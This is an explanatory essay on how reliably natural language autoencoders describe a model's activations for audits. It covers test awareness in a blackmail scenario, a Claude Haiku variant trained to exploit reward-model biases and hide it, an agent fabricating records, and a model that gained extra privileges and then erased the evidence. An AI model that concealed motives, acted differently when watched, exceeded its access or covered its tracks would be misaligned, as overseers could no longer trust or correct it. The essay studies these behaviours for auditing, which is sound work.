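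A test with known answers makes the interpretation more plausible. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for the small model Qwen3-8B and applied them to English essays by people with nine different first languages. They asked Qwen3-8B for the writer's first language, and for two other attributes of other texts, in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text. The activations apparently contained information about the writer that the model did not use when asked directly.

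Another case in the system card also involved faulty training data. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. Researchers already suspected that it had memorized a wrong answer. A description of its activation while it read the problem included "the standard answer is 48". This is wrong as geometry, but training had rewarded the model for answering 48 because the answer key was wrong. As in the Russian case, a description that was false about the text was still informative about the model's training.

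### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that Kyle, an engineer who is about to replace it, is having an affair, and the testers watch for blackmail. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No training data could confirm that Claude had this suspicion.

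Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower Claude's suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They obtained descriptions for 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript, and an automated grader decided whether each description mentioned a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did.

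| Change | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Using tests instead of real conversations | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of coding sessions and under 1% of ordinary chats |
| Adding or subtracting a "being tested" direction in Claude's activations | Higher or lower | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be chance |

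On seven of the ten tests with rates above 5%, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's summary gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether Claude acts destructively while coding.

Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This suggests that the grader interprets the descriptions much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions are true. Agreement of 97% is also too low to rule out frequent false alarms. If the grader wrongly detected a test in 3% of unrelated descriptions, independently each time, about 78% of transcripts would contain at least one false alarm among their 50 descriptions. The low rates in real conversations are better evidence that false alarms are rare. The grader flagged only two of 50 coding sessions (4%), which implies fewer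 than one false alarm per 1,000 descriptions, and both sessions turned out to be conversations about designing tests.

Both the comparison with real conversations and the rewritten prompts have a weakness, because the text changes along with Claude's presumed suspicion. The writer is a capable language model, so it might recognize a benchmark's format from an activation even if Claude had drawn no conclusion from that format. In one description that counted as aware, the writer stated only that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench.

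Changing the activations directly avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers calculated the added direction from a prompt that told Claude it was being tested, so the writer may have been reporting what they had put in. Since these weaknesses differ, the three results together are fairly good evidence that the measure follows Claude's awareness of tests. They are not evidence that every sentence in a description is true, since a description could be right that Claude suspects a test but wrong that Claude feels manipulated.

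The direction of the rates is more informative than their size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than Claude expressed in writing. It sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to Claude's explicit statements did not mention a test. The system card had reported "very high rates" of unwritten awareness on the same test, also from 50 tokens, so the rates may depend heavily on the details of the tool and the grader.

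Editing a description can show whether it is connected to the model's behavior. In one experiment, Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the edit to alter Claude's activity, as they had done with the rabbit and the mouse. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, which suggests that the description contained information that influenced the answer. The effect may not generalize, because Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

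### A model with a planted motive

Experimenters can also build a model with a secret that they know and the auditor does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier project. It had first been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, the study listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

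The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use various tools. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic's summary, an auditor without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of the target's response and found this identified as a known bias of reward models.

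The NLA clearly helped, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the older rules undervalued. That seems reasonable, but it tends to favor reports that use an NLA.

The source of the successful descriptions is less clear. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented documents, but its writer started as a copy of the target, so the writer had already learned about the Oxford study. It may have mentioned the study because of that earlier learning rather than because the activation contained it. The descriptions would then be unreliable reports on the activation, but the auditor would still have found the secret.

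A description can therefore be a useful lead even if it is false. An auditor checks a lead before relying on it, so a false one wastes only the time spent checking it. If ten leads take an hour each to check and one exposes a hidden motive, the ten hours were probably well spent, even though the other nine descriptions were misleading. But someone who cites a description as a finding without checking it needs that particular description to be true.

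Usefulness and truth can change in opposite directions. Lek and colleagues found that, during training, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behavior while their unsupported claims increased. Better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful descriptions either. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs initially got better at revealing when a book was written and how a model had solved a math problem. With more training they got worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving.

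### Which descriptions to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust the theme of a description more than its details, because their NLA's claims about themes are more accurate. They also trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several tokens. To test this second rule, they obtained descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared in those of the earlier tokens. Recurring claims were more likely to be true.

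Both rules rest on claims about the text, because only those could be checked. Applying the rules to claims about a model's beliefs or intentions assumes that the writer makes similar mistakes in both kinds of claim, which nobody has shown.

Recurrence is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because one writer produces all the descriptions and neighboring activations probably have a lot in common. The same mistake can therefore recur, and a true claim may appear only occasionally. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Someone who read only one description would probably miss it, but reading ten would give them a 78% to 96% chance of seeing it if the positions were independent.

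A detail can occasionally be the most valuable part of a description. In one case from the system card, a prompt followed the format of a published experiment about a fictional company, Jones Foods. Claude's reply contained nothing from the experiment, but the descriptions named Jones Foods and frequently mentioned December 2024, the month the researchers released their paper. An auditor who ignored all details would have missed this, even though the name and date were easy to check.

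Rewarding accuracy can also make a writer avoid details. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones throughout an NLA's training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer. Given a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event, "likely university setting", involving Korean language or culture. Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' scale.

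### Records that agents write for themselves

Notes that an agent writes and later reads are ordinary textual states. They should often be easier to audit than activations, because there may be a log of what the agent did to check them against. For example, Lidayan and colleagues' game summaries contain invented moves, which anyone can find by comparing a summary with the record of the game.

An agent that ignores or repairs its own false note can still succeed at the task. Auditors therefore have to inspect notes from successful tasks as well as failed ones.

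A false record can also go unnoticed because nobody has relied on it yet. Bazzani and Mossing designed 62 clerical tasks, such as checking a status, that were impossible to complete. They kept the episodes in which Qwen3-8B reliably made up the missing information and did not admit it. NLA descriptions sometimes revealed the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records", and the false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs. The fabrications were in replies, not stored notes, but an agent that later read one back would have little reason to doubt it.

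### Successes that get published

Readers cannot tell from published audits how often descriptions mislead. Auditors have much more reason to write up a lead that uncovered faulty training data than one that found nothing, so the few published successes could have come from 20 investigations or from 2,000.

Some published cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, that found a way to gain extra access privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. That is probably right, but anyone who knew what the model had done would guess the same motive, so the case is weak evidence that the NLA can detect motives.

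The auditing benchmark avoids selection by counting every attempt, but researchers planted the secret. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring behavior, without choosing cases in which an NLA had already helped. Its system collected 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, looked for unexpected behavior and edited the prompts to find the causes. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the function's parameters were called "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", the model made the mistake in only one.

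A separate model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and an NLA. Adding the NLA did not improve predictions for either model studied, and predictors from three companies gave similar results. The descriptions did affect the predictions, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled the predictor or left out what mattered.

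The descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature of the prompt and the behavior. But they stated that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it, so the predictor had to guess. Auditors in the Russian case also couldn't tell at first whether the word "vodka" caused the model's behavior, so they changed the word and ran the model again to find out.

Karvonen and colleagues measured whether descriptions help with prediction, so their result does not give a rate of false descriptions either. To estimate how often descriptions mislead auditors, a company would have to record every lead before anyone checked it and then publish how each one turned out.
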